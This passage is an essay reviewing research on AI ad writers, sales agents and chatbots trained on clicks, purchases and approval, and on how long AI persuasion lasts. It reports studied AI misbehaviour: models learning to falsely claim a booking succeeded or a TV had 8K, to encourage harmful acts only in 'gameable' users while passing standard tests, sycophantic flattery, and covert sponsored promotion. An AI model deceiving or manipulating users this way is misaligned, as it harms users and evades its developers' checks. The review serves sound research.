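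More rounds of training would not correct this, since the training pairs have the same weakness. If people become less willing to click on all ads, both texts in a pair lose clicks and the same one still wins. Training could correct for fatigue with only one style, such as headlines phrased as questions. Texts in that style would start to lose, and a model that keeps learning from new results would move to another.

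Of the four losses, the test could have detected only a weaker response to the advertisers who used AdLlama or to its style. Even this would be hard to see in the main result, which adds up all ten weeks. If people left Facebook, both groups of advertisers lost them, so comparing the groups would not show the loss. Meta did not ask viewers whether they were satisfied or what they believed about the products.

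### Shopping titles trained on two weeks of clicks

Alibaba has trained a model to write product titles for ads on its shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model, unlike AdLlama, learned from clicks on AI-written titles. The researchers first had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating the style of successful titles. They ran these alongside the human-written titles for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic.

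The researchers built 500,000 training pairs, each matching an AI-written title with a human one that had a lower CTR. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gain. They also ran an identical test in parallel and halved the weight of any pair in which the AI-written title did not win again. This reduced the influence of luck, which was considerable because many products had few views.

They then tested the trained model for two weeks on a million other products. Its titles beat the human ones for 60.2% of products, and CTR was 4.76% higher overall. Titles from a model given only simple instructions had a CTR 9.83% lower than the human titles, so training on clicks made a large difference. Some of the gain may be good for shoppers, because many human titles were strings of keywords and the new ones were easier to read.

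When the platform used the model on all its traffic from late 2024, CTR rose 1.11% and revenue per thousand showings rose 1.02%. The smaller gain at full rollout doesn't necessarily mean that shoppers got used to the new titles, because it comes from a different comparison and the rollout may have covered a different mix of products and ads.

The researchers compared titles for the same product, so a shopper who looked at many products probably saw both kinds. As with AdLlama, a general loss of attention would lower both CTRs and leave the comparison almost unchanged. The researchers measured nothing that would show whether shoppers left or became dissatisfied, or whether their beliefs faded.

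AI-written ads do not always get more clicks. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. In one, AI rewrote the titles of Google ads for half of 1.2 million products. After twelve days, these ads had fewer views and clicks, and sales were 4.5% lower, though the sales difference could be due to chance. The researchers think the model left out words that matter in ads because nobody had adapted it to advertising.

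Another experiment replaced some of the retailer's standard push notifications with 2.7 million different AI-written ones. On the first day, the share of people who bought something was 3% higher in the group that could receive them. The experiment ran for about a month, but Fang and colleagues analyzed only the first day because the experiment included 13.7 million people. Data from the rest of the month could have shown whether people soon stopped responding or muted the app.

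### A sales agent that keeps contacting the same merchants

Fatigue should matter even more for an agent that repeatedly contacts the same people. *SPAR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, which Alibaba's wholesale site 1688 has tested. The agent keeps notes on every merchant it talks to and a shared playbook of up to 50 sales strategies. The language model itself does not change, but the agent is still an optimizer because it changes what it tells merchants based on which conversations lead to a sale.

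After each conversation, a language model judges whether the strategy caused the result or whether something else did, such as a cut in the merchant's budget. Only results that it attributes to the strategy count toward

confidence = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

A new strategy starts with a confidence of 50%. After eight successes and two failures, its confidence is 9/12, or 75%. SPAR promotes strategies whose confidence stays high and retires those that do badly. For example, it promoted mentioning earlier conversations when calling a merchant again, after that strategy had 108 successes.

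Alibaba tested SPAR and several alternatives on more than 200,000 merchants, with over 30,000 in each group. SPAR had a 15.8% higher conversion rate than the same language model without the notes or the playbook, and it needed 9.2% fewer conversations. With a fixed playbook, the gain in conversion rate was only 9.6%, so learning from results accounted for a good part of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues say that fewer conversations also mean less fatigue for merchants, but they didn't measure fatigue. The claim is plausible, since sales experts who read the conversations found that SPAR repeated earlier questions or arguments in 13% of its follow-ups, compared with 35% for the basic model. The researchers counted a purchase within seven days of the last contact as a conversion, so a merchant who gave in and bought on the third call, then blocked the number, would count as a success.

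SPAR's way of attributing failures could also keep it from detecting fatigue. Suppose a merchant refuses a good offer because earlier calls were annoying. If the language model attributes the refusal to an outside cause, the refusal does not affect the playbook. If it attributes the refusal to the strategy used that day, SPAR penalizes the wrong strategy. Either way, the system does not learn that it called too often.

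The published outcomes cover too short a period to show whether merchants eventually respond less or leave, and they don't measure merchants' satisfaction or beliefs. Because Alibaba assigned merchants to groups at random, it could still find out whether SPAR makes them less responsive over time. It would have to contact both groups in the same way some months later and count how many answer and how many buy.

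### Javo's trial on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the longest trial of an AI sales agent. It tested Javo, a chat agent for shops, hotels and other businesses. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that makes and operates Javo, and does not claim that the study was registered or had independent statistical review.

The company built Javo by training an open language model on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The model first learned to write the seller's next message. It then learned from 190,000 pairs of messages sent at similar points in a conversation. In each pair, one message came before progress, such as a booking, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Finally, the company used 34,000 examples to train the model not to offer discounts the shop hadn't authorized or make claims missing from the catalog, to answer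 honestly when asked whether it was an AI, and to transfer customers to a human on request.

The constraints clearly affected performance in laboratory tests. The next table gives scores out of 10 on SalesLLM, where the agent tries to sell to a simulated customer, and the percentage of tasks completed in the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent must use a shop's tools and follow its policies.

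| Version | Sales score | Tool use and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Trained to imitate sellers | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without constraints | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training with constraints (Javo) | 7.01 | 73% |

Training on sales without the constraint examples left the model worse at tool use and policy than it was before training. Selecting on the sales score alone would still favor that version. Its lead in sales is small enough to be chance, but it scored 15 points lower than the constrained version on tool use and policy. Javo's constraints therefore seem to have prevented few sales, at least with simulated customers. The company did not test the unconstrained version on real customers, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been less likely to return.

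The field trial ran from May 1 to September 30, 2026, with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. The trial randomly assigned each visitor to Javo, a similar agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, a fourth group got human chat staff. Visitors stayed in the same group throughout. On the 85 sites that sold directly, revenue per visitor after refunds and cancellations was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

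The company had set limits on harm in advance, and Javo stayed within them. Customers returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% without an agent, and canceled 11.9% of bookings, compared with 12.2%. There were 0.18 complaints per thousand visitors, compared with 0.20. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of a sample of Javo's messages.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 is harder to believe. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo, although only about 8% of visitors wrote to either agent. Everyone else had the same experience in both groups, so the whole difference must come from that 8%. Their conversion rate was 21.6% higher with Javo. Unless they also spent much more per order, these visitors would have to bring in about 78% of all revenue (16.9 / 21.6) to explain the difference. The figures Tannenbaum used to plan the trial implied that they would make about 29% of purchases,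 and Tannenbaum expected revenue to rise by only 1% to 4%. The two revenue results also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent at all. Outsiders would need the data to judge whether these numbers can be right.

Of the possible later losses, the trial could have detected dissatisfaction strong enough to cause returns or complaints. It could also have detected some customers leaving, because revenue per visitor includes people who never came back, but only if they would otherwise have bought again before the end of September. Tannenbaum also estimated the effect separately for each week. A steady fall could be a sign of a weaker response, but seasons and new visitors also change the weekly effect. Nobody measured beliefs. The paper acknowledges that five months is too short to capture repeat purchases, customers' lifetime value or effects on a brand, and cites Google's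 research on ad blindness to explain why this matters.

In a later paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum says the trial does not show why Javo sold more. The paper also reports a very small experiment with a general-purpose model and five invented shopping problems. The model proposed a next step in all five cases when told to act as a salesperson, and in two otherwise. It clearly recommended the right product in three cases either way.

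### Trials with outside researchers

Fang and colleagues provide somewhat more independent evidence. Two of the five authors had consulted for the retailer and a third worked there, but the other two report no conflicts of interest. In their best-known experiment, 44,614 people asked a question before buying. A random two thirds could talk to an AI chatbot, while the rest got an automatic message that no service was available. Over two months, sales per person were 16.3% higher in the chatbot group. About 7.3% of that group bought something, compared with 6.0% of the control group, and buyers in both groups spent about the same amount on average.

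A message refusing help may drive customers away, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. The study therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff, and the chatbot alone did about as well. When it could pass difficult questions to a human, customers spent 11.5% more than with human staff alone, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

The researchers tracked product returns for a year after each purchase and found no increase. The share of good ratings rose by 4.5%, which may be chance. These measures could have revealed dissatisfaction among buyers, but the researchers found none. They could not tell whether customers later responded less or left, because product returns show what people thought of their first purchase, not whether they used the chatbot again. The experiment also compared having a chatbot with not having one, so it does not show what happens when a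 company trains the chatbot to sell.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran fully academic experiments on a chatbot with hidden instructions to promote certain books. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, and secretly designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning added to the chatbot, the share was 55.5%, which is not a statistically significant difference from 61.2%.

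Afterwards, people could keep the book or take a dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group and by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it.

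This suggests why AI persuasion might not wear out its audience, at least for a while. People learn to ignore a seller only if they notice that its advice was bad. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6% reported any bias. A company could therefore keep customers responding for a long time without serving them well, then suddenly lose some of that response if the practice became public. The experiment could detect dissatisfaction, including any that appeared only after disclosure. Because it had only one session, it could not show whether people would avoid the chatbot next time or still believe what it had told them.

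A sale can also seem to be going well when the customer does not trust the seller. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied an AI consultant that sold matchmaking services to parents in China (*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, 2026). They rated how far each conversation had moved toward a sale and, separately, how much the parent seemed to trust the consultant. The AI reached the closing stage in 72% of its conversations, but no parent reached the researchers' threshold for trust. The conversations were not a random sample, and the ratings came from transcripts, not from the parents. The ratings could therefore show distrust during a conversation but not any later losses.

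### A test that would settle the question

To test AI-written ads, a platform would have to randomly assign logged-in viewers to two groups. Each participating advertiser would supply two texts for every ad, one from the click-trained writer and one from a model that only imitates good ads. One group would see only the click-trained texts from all of these advertisers, and the other would see only the imitations. The platform would split each advertiser's budget equally between the groups so that extra clicks in one could not use up the money for the other.

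The test should last at least six months. On the curve Google found, 98% of the learned effect appears within six months if half of it appears in the first 30 days, and 88% if half takes 60 days. Pandora's listeners took over a year to show the full effect of extra ads, so platforms that can run the test for a year should do so.

Everyone would then see the same mix of click-trained texts and imitations for a month-long post-period. If the group that had earlier seen click-trained ads clicks less on both kinds, its members have become less willing to click on ads in general. If it clicks less only on the click-trained texts, they have learned to skip just that style.

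The test has to be large enough to detect a small loss. If all ads gain 6.7% in clicks, as AdLlama's did, a learned loss of 6.3% cancels the gain. But if only one ad in five comes from the click-trained writer, total clicks rise by just 1.3%, and a loss of about 1.3% across all ads is enough to cancel that. Suppose people click on an average of three ads a month, with a standard deviation of six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% loss, the platform needs

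16 × (6 / 0.03)² = 640,000 people per group

(The click figures are invented, and 16 is a standard approximation.) Facebook can do this easily. Most shops can't, but they could detect a 5% loss with about 26,000 people per group.

Each of the four losses needs its own outcome:

| Loss | What to compare between the groups |
|---|---|
| Weaker response | Clicks and purchases per person on the same ads in the post-period |
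| Departure | Active days, and the share of people who have left or installed an ad blocker |
| Dissatisfaction | Returns, complaints, and a survey of randomly chosen people about ads they clicked on |
| Fading belief | Answers to a question about the product after a week and after six months |

The last row also needs a third group that never sees the ad. In every row, the platform has to count everyone it originally assigned, including people who have since left. It should also compare total purchases, minus returns, over the whole test.

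A sales agent needs a similar test with customers who have accounts. One group would get the agent trained on sales, another would get the same model and tools without that training, and a third would get no agent. People buy less often than they click, so the test should run for a year. In the post-period, everyone would get the agent without sales training, and the company would compare how many people start a conversation, how many buy and how many come back. For an agent like SPAR that contacts people first, a human salesperson could make every merchant the same offer without knowing which group the merchant was in. Merchants who have blocked the company's calls would count as not buying.

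## Testing chatbots trained on user approval

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT learn partly from approval. Users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or paid raters pick the better of two answers, and training makes the approved kind of answer more likely. Approval has one advantage over a click, since people give it after reading the answer, but they usually give it before acting on the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the reply within a minute but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

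People may approve of a chatbot's answer because it is useful or because it flatters them. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to agree with people or praise them whether or not they are right. If approval works like ad clicks, training on it should increase flattery, and people should eventually tire of it. There is good evidence that flattery increases, but little sign so far that people tire of it.

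### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it praised them absurdly. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Three days after the release, OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

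The more detailed of OpenAI's two explanations, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how training scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

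In a made-up example, a plain answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the plain answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the new version based on the users' response and later said this was the wrong decision.

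OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The public facts don't show a short-run gain turning into a long-run loss, as happened with clickbait at Facebook, though OpenAI's account sounds similar. Everyone had the update for only a few days, and OpenAI didn't say in either explanation whether people then used ChatGPT less. The two measures the company is known to have had, approval and daily return, both favored the flattering version. OpenAI withdrew it because employees and vocal users thought it behaved badly, and vocal users may not be typical.

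### Engagement goals after the withdrawal

The version that OpenAI restored was also fairly flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and this was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding.

In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

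OpenAI described its aim at that time as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is only partly sound, since people can keep returning to something they get little from, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over bad behavior even when A/B tests look good. This commitment matters most when flattery raises daily use, because the release will then look good on usage figures.

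### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Training on approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they retrained each model on the new ratings and used it in the next round.

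In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the problem. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A real customer might discover the lie at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning these users would approve if the model encouraged them to do something harmful. The model learned to recognize gameable users from clues about their character and encouraged them to act harmfully, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

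The next table uses invented approval rates to show why training leads to this result.

| What the model does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Training avoids giving harmful encouragement to everyone because that would sharply lower approval. Giving it to only a few users raises average approval by one percentage point, which would look like a modest improvement in an A/B test. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones. Standard tests may reveal none, because their questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior. After training with 2% gameable users, the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests were the same as before.

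Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. The model still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but its scores on the standard tests improved, which could give a developer false confidence. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

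The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers deliberately included some who reward bad behavior. They acknowledge that one setting, in which users had good experiences after harmful actions, was unrealistic. The results therefore show what this kind of training does if some users reward bad behavior, but not how common such users are. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so the results also show that a very short reward horizon is enough to produce these effects.

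### Asking for the rating after the consequences

A developer could avoid some of these problems by asking people for a rating once they know how things turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS*. They trained shopping assistants that could see every product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

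When the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, it began to claim that televisions had 8K when they did not. In the alternative method, a language model simulated the purchase and showed the evaluator whether the product met the shopper's needs before the evaluator rated the conversation. A false claim no longer helped, because the simulated television lacked 8K whatever the assistant had said.

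The researchers measured how well each shopper did:

- buying nothing scores 0
- buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1
- buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1

They then tested the two assistants on 200 people, assigning half to each. People rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after any buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return the product.

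| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' initial ratings were so close that the difference could easily be due to chance. A company that looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant, even though people who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Among these users, the initial rating had no significant correlation with how good the purchase was.

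The experiment was artificial in several ways. The researchers told people what to shop for and generated the assistant's answers in advance, and a language model produced the ratings used in training. The method also needs a simulator that can predict the likely consequences of an answer. Simulating what happens to a marriage after a piece of advice is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations will need more elaborate simulations.

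Like people who click on a misleading ad, these shoppers soon learned they had reason to be disappointed. They might well trust the assistant less next time, but the experiment ended after one purchase.

### Flattering chatbots seem to keep their users

People who get flattering advice about their own lives may never find out that it was bad. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

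In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified. People who got the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

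This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, since the other chatbot disapproved of what people had done. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They asked 500 people to talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose which one they would most want to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

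The same researchers ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. People in three groups each had 12 conversations with one of the chatbots, and a fourth group had none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, rather than responding to it less each week as they would if flattery wore out like a misleading ad. This feeling also grew faster than in the neutral group. Over time, they found the conversations equally or slightly less helpful, but still more helpful than the other groups did.

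By the end, people in the flattering group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

The experiment does not show whether people would have kept using the flattering chatbot without being paid. About 16% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete the study, with no significant difference between the groups, but everyone who finished all 12 conversations earned a $10 bonus. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)* did follow unpaid use. It assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later how much they still used them. However, comparing a chatbot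 with word games cannot separate the effect of flattery from everything else a chatbot offers.

The best evidence on whether flattery actually brings users back is therefore OpenAI's A/B test, in which more people returned each day to the flattering version. The result comes from employees' accounts, which give no figures, and the test was probably too short to show whether the gain would last. Still, the result is consistent with what people said and chose in the randomized studies. No study described here found that flattery drove users away over time.

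### Why flattery does not wear out like a misleading ad

People can learn to ignore misleading ads because they see the poor page an ad leads to within seconds and know which click took them there. But suppose a chatbot tells someone they were right not to apologize to a friend. They feel better immediately. If the friendship weakens, that happens weeks later, and they may blame the friend and even have more reason to talk to the chatbot.

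| Message | When the person discovers the problem | Effect on later response |
|---|---|---|
| Ad that oversells its landing page | Within seconds | People click less on ads |
| False claim about a product | When they use it | Satisfaction drops; nobody measured return |
| Flattering personal advice | Much later, or never | People say they want to return more |

Response can therefore stay steady or even grow while the person's interests suffer. To detect the harm, a company would have to measure outcomes outside the chatbot, such as whether people made up with their friends, and compare them between randomly assigned groups.

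OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation. It may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of the people for whom ChatGPT became an echo chamber had used it for many hours a day. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, but they show that a highly engaged user can be in serious trouble.

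Obvious flattery may still drive some users away, as the complaints about GPT-4o suggest. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 45.4% of people preferred one of the other two chatbots. Flattering everyone in the same way will annoy many users, but a system could avoid most of these complaints by learning who likes flattery, much as Williams and colleagues' model kept the approval of the 98%.

### Ads inside chatbots

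Chatbots now also carry ads, so the same service can have both problems. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to the AI-written summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) notes that the ads appear on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans.

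Ads shown separately from a chatbot's answer could make users less responsive to ads over time, as search ads do. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads got clicks at a reasonable rate but that the problem came after the click. If the ads disappoint people, OpenAI has the same reason as Google to improve them.

Advertising inside the answer is harder for people to learn to avoid. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged it. Users can protect themselves to some extent. In the paper's own tests, briefly asking for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But people have little reason to ask for one unless they suspect that the answer contains advertising.

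In Salvi and colleagues' book-shopping experiments, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when a chatbot promoted books without trying to hide it. Those who did notice could usually tell which book it was promoting, so the hard part was becoming suspicious at all. People in every chatbot group were also more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, though no more confident that their book suited them. A company that judged the sales chatbot by satisfaction would have concluded that it served customers better than the search page. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants in their study of undisclosed ads said the AI had influenced their decisions.

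Even mild promotion can backfire once people learn of it. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot only listed sponsored books first, the share of people who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points after disclosure. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses (2026)* surveyed 48 people, and more than a third of the comments raised worries about trust and objectivity. The sample is small, and people's worries in April 2025 do not show how they behave now that the ads exist.

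Some researchers have begun to measure trust separately from clicks. *LLMAdBench (2026)* shows people two versions of an answer with an ad. It asks which ad they would be more likely to click and separately asks which version seems more trustworthy and less manipulative. This can reveal an ad that gains clicks at the expense of trust, but only from people's first impressions.

To find out whether ads weaken trust over time, OpenAI would need a random group of users who see no ads for a year or more, like the one at Facebook. It could then give that group and a group that had seen ads the same unsponsored answers. If the second group followed the recommendations less often, or checked them elsewhere more often, the ads would have reduced trust in the chatbot's ordinary answers too.

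## Judging how dangerous a short-sighted persuader is

A system trained on clicks, purchases or thumbs-up ratings gets no reward for anything that happens months later. One reassuring argument is that such a system will learn tricks that make people act at once, and that people will learn to resist them. If so, its commercial success would be weak evidence that it can change what people believe.

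AdLlama's training rewarded ad text for winning clicks, but not for whether readers still believed its claims a year later. Google found that bad ads make people less willing to click, so a system trained on clicks may become less persuasive over time, at least with people who see its messages often.

### Getting people to act and changing their minds

Experiments also suggest that getting people to act takes different skills from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked to an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, while a control group talked to one about a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

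Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue increased support for the petition the most but signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effects on support and on signing had a correlation of only 0.05.

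The conversations mostly changed the views of people who did not already support the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who did. A system rewarded for signatures could therefore do well by prompting supporters to sign, without learning to convince anyone else.

This is good evidence that one skill doesn't guarantee the other. But with only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. The conversations also raised average support for the petitions a little.

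Training on sales can also spread a false belief unintentionally. If a chatbot sells more vitamins by telling customers that vitamins prevent colds, training on purchases will make that claim more common, and some customers may believe it for years. The effects can outlast a short reward horizon because the horizon only limits which outcomes the training counts.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

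The best-known evidence of lasting effects comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed and present counterevidence tailored to each person. Across two experiments with 2,044 believers, belief fell by about 20%. When the researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, the effect remained.

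In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about this paper. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, still show a reduction of about 20% and an effect after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

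Political opinions seem to return toward their earlier level faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters, tried to change people's views on British policy. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining effect is statistically significant but imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect.

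Several smaller studies followed people for two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used an AI dialogue to make people more aware that they might be wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested whether chatbots could shift moral judgments.

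| Study | What the AI tried to change | People | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Up to 748 in the follow-up | 2 months | Effect still present |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Political opinions | Part of a study of 76,977 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Political opinions | 2,782 | 5–10 months | 14% |
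| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 400 | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral judgments | About 50 | 2 weeks | Slightly more than at first, but very imprecise |
| *Morally Programmed LLMs* | Moral leanings | About 60 in each of two groups | 2 weeks | Some fading in one group, none detectable in the other |

The results for political opinions suggest that much of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, not 14%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and models. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because people rarely hear a detailed answer to their own reasons, whereas they keep hearing political arguments from both sides.

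None of these systems learned from clicks or sales. They followed instructions to persuade, and in the political studies they mostly used facts and claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did train some models on immediate changes in opinion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a program that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's view, then had it choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. The one-month follow-up came from an earlier experiment, so it doesn't show how long the extra persuasion lasted.

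It is also unclear how much such training helps in general. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate persuasive arguments, then trained it further on pairs of more and less persuasive ones. They had 835 people read texts from the different models. The first stage increased the texts' effect on attitudes, but the second added almost nothing. The researchers measured attitudes only right after people read the texts.

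No published study appears to have measured whether people took an action and then what the same people believed months later. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both signatures and opinions, but right after the conversation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of AI manipulation that did the same, with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up on both opinions and donations after several months, but they tested the two on different people and topics.

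### People rarely notice when an AI misleads them

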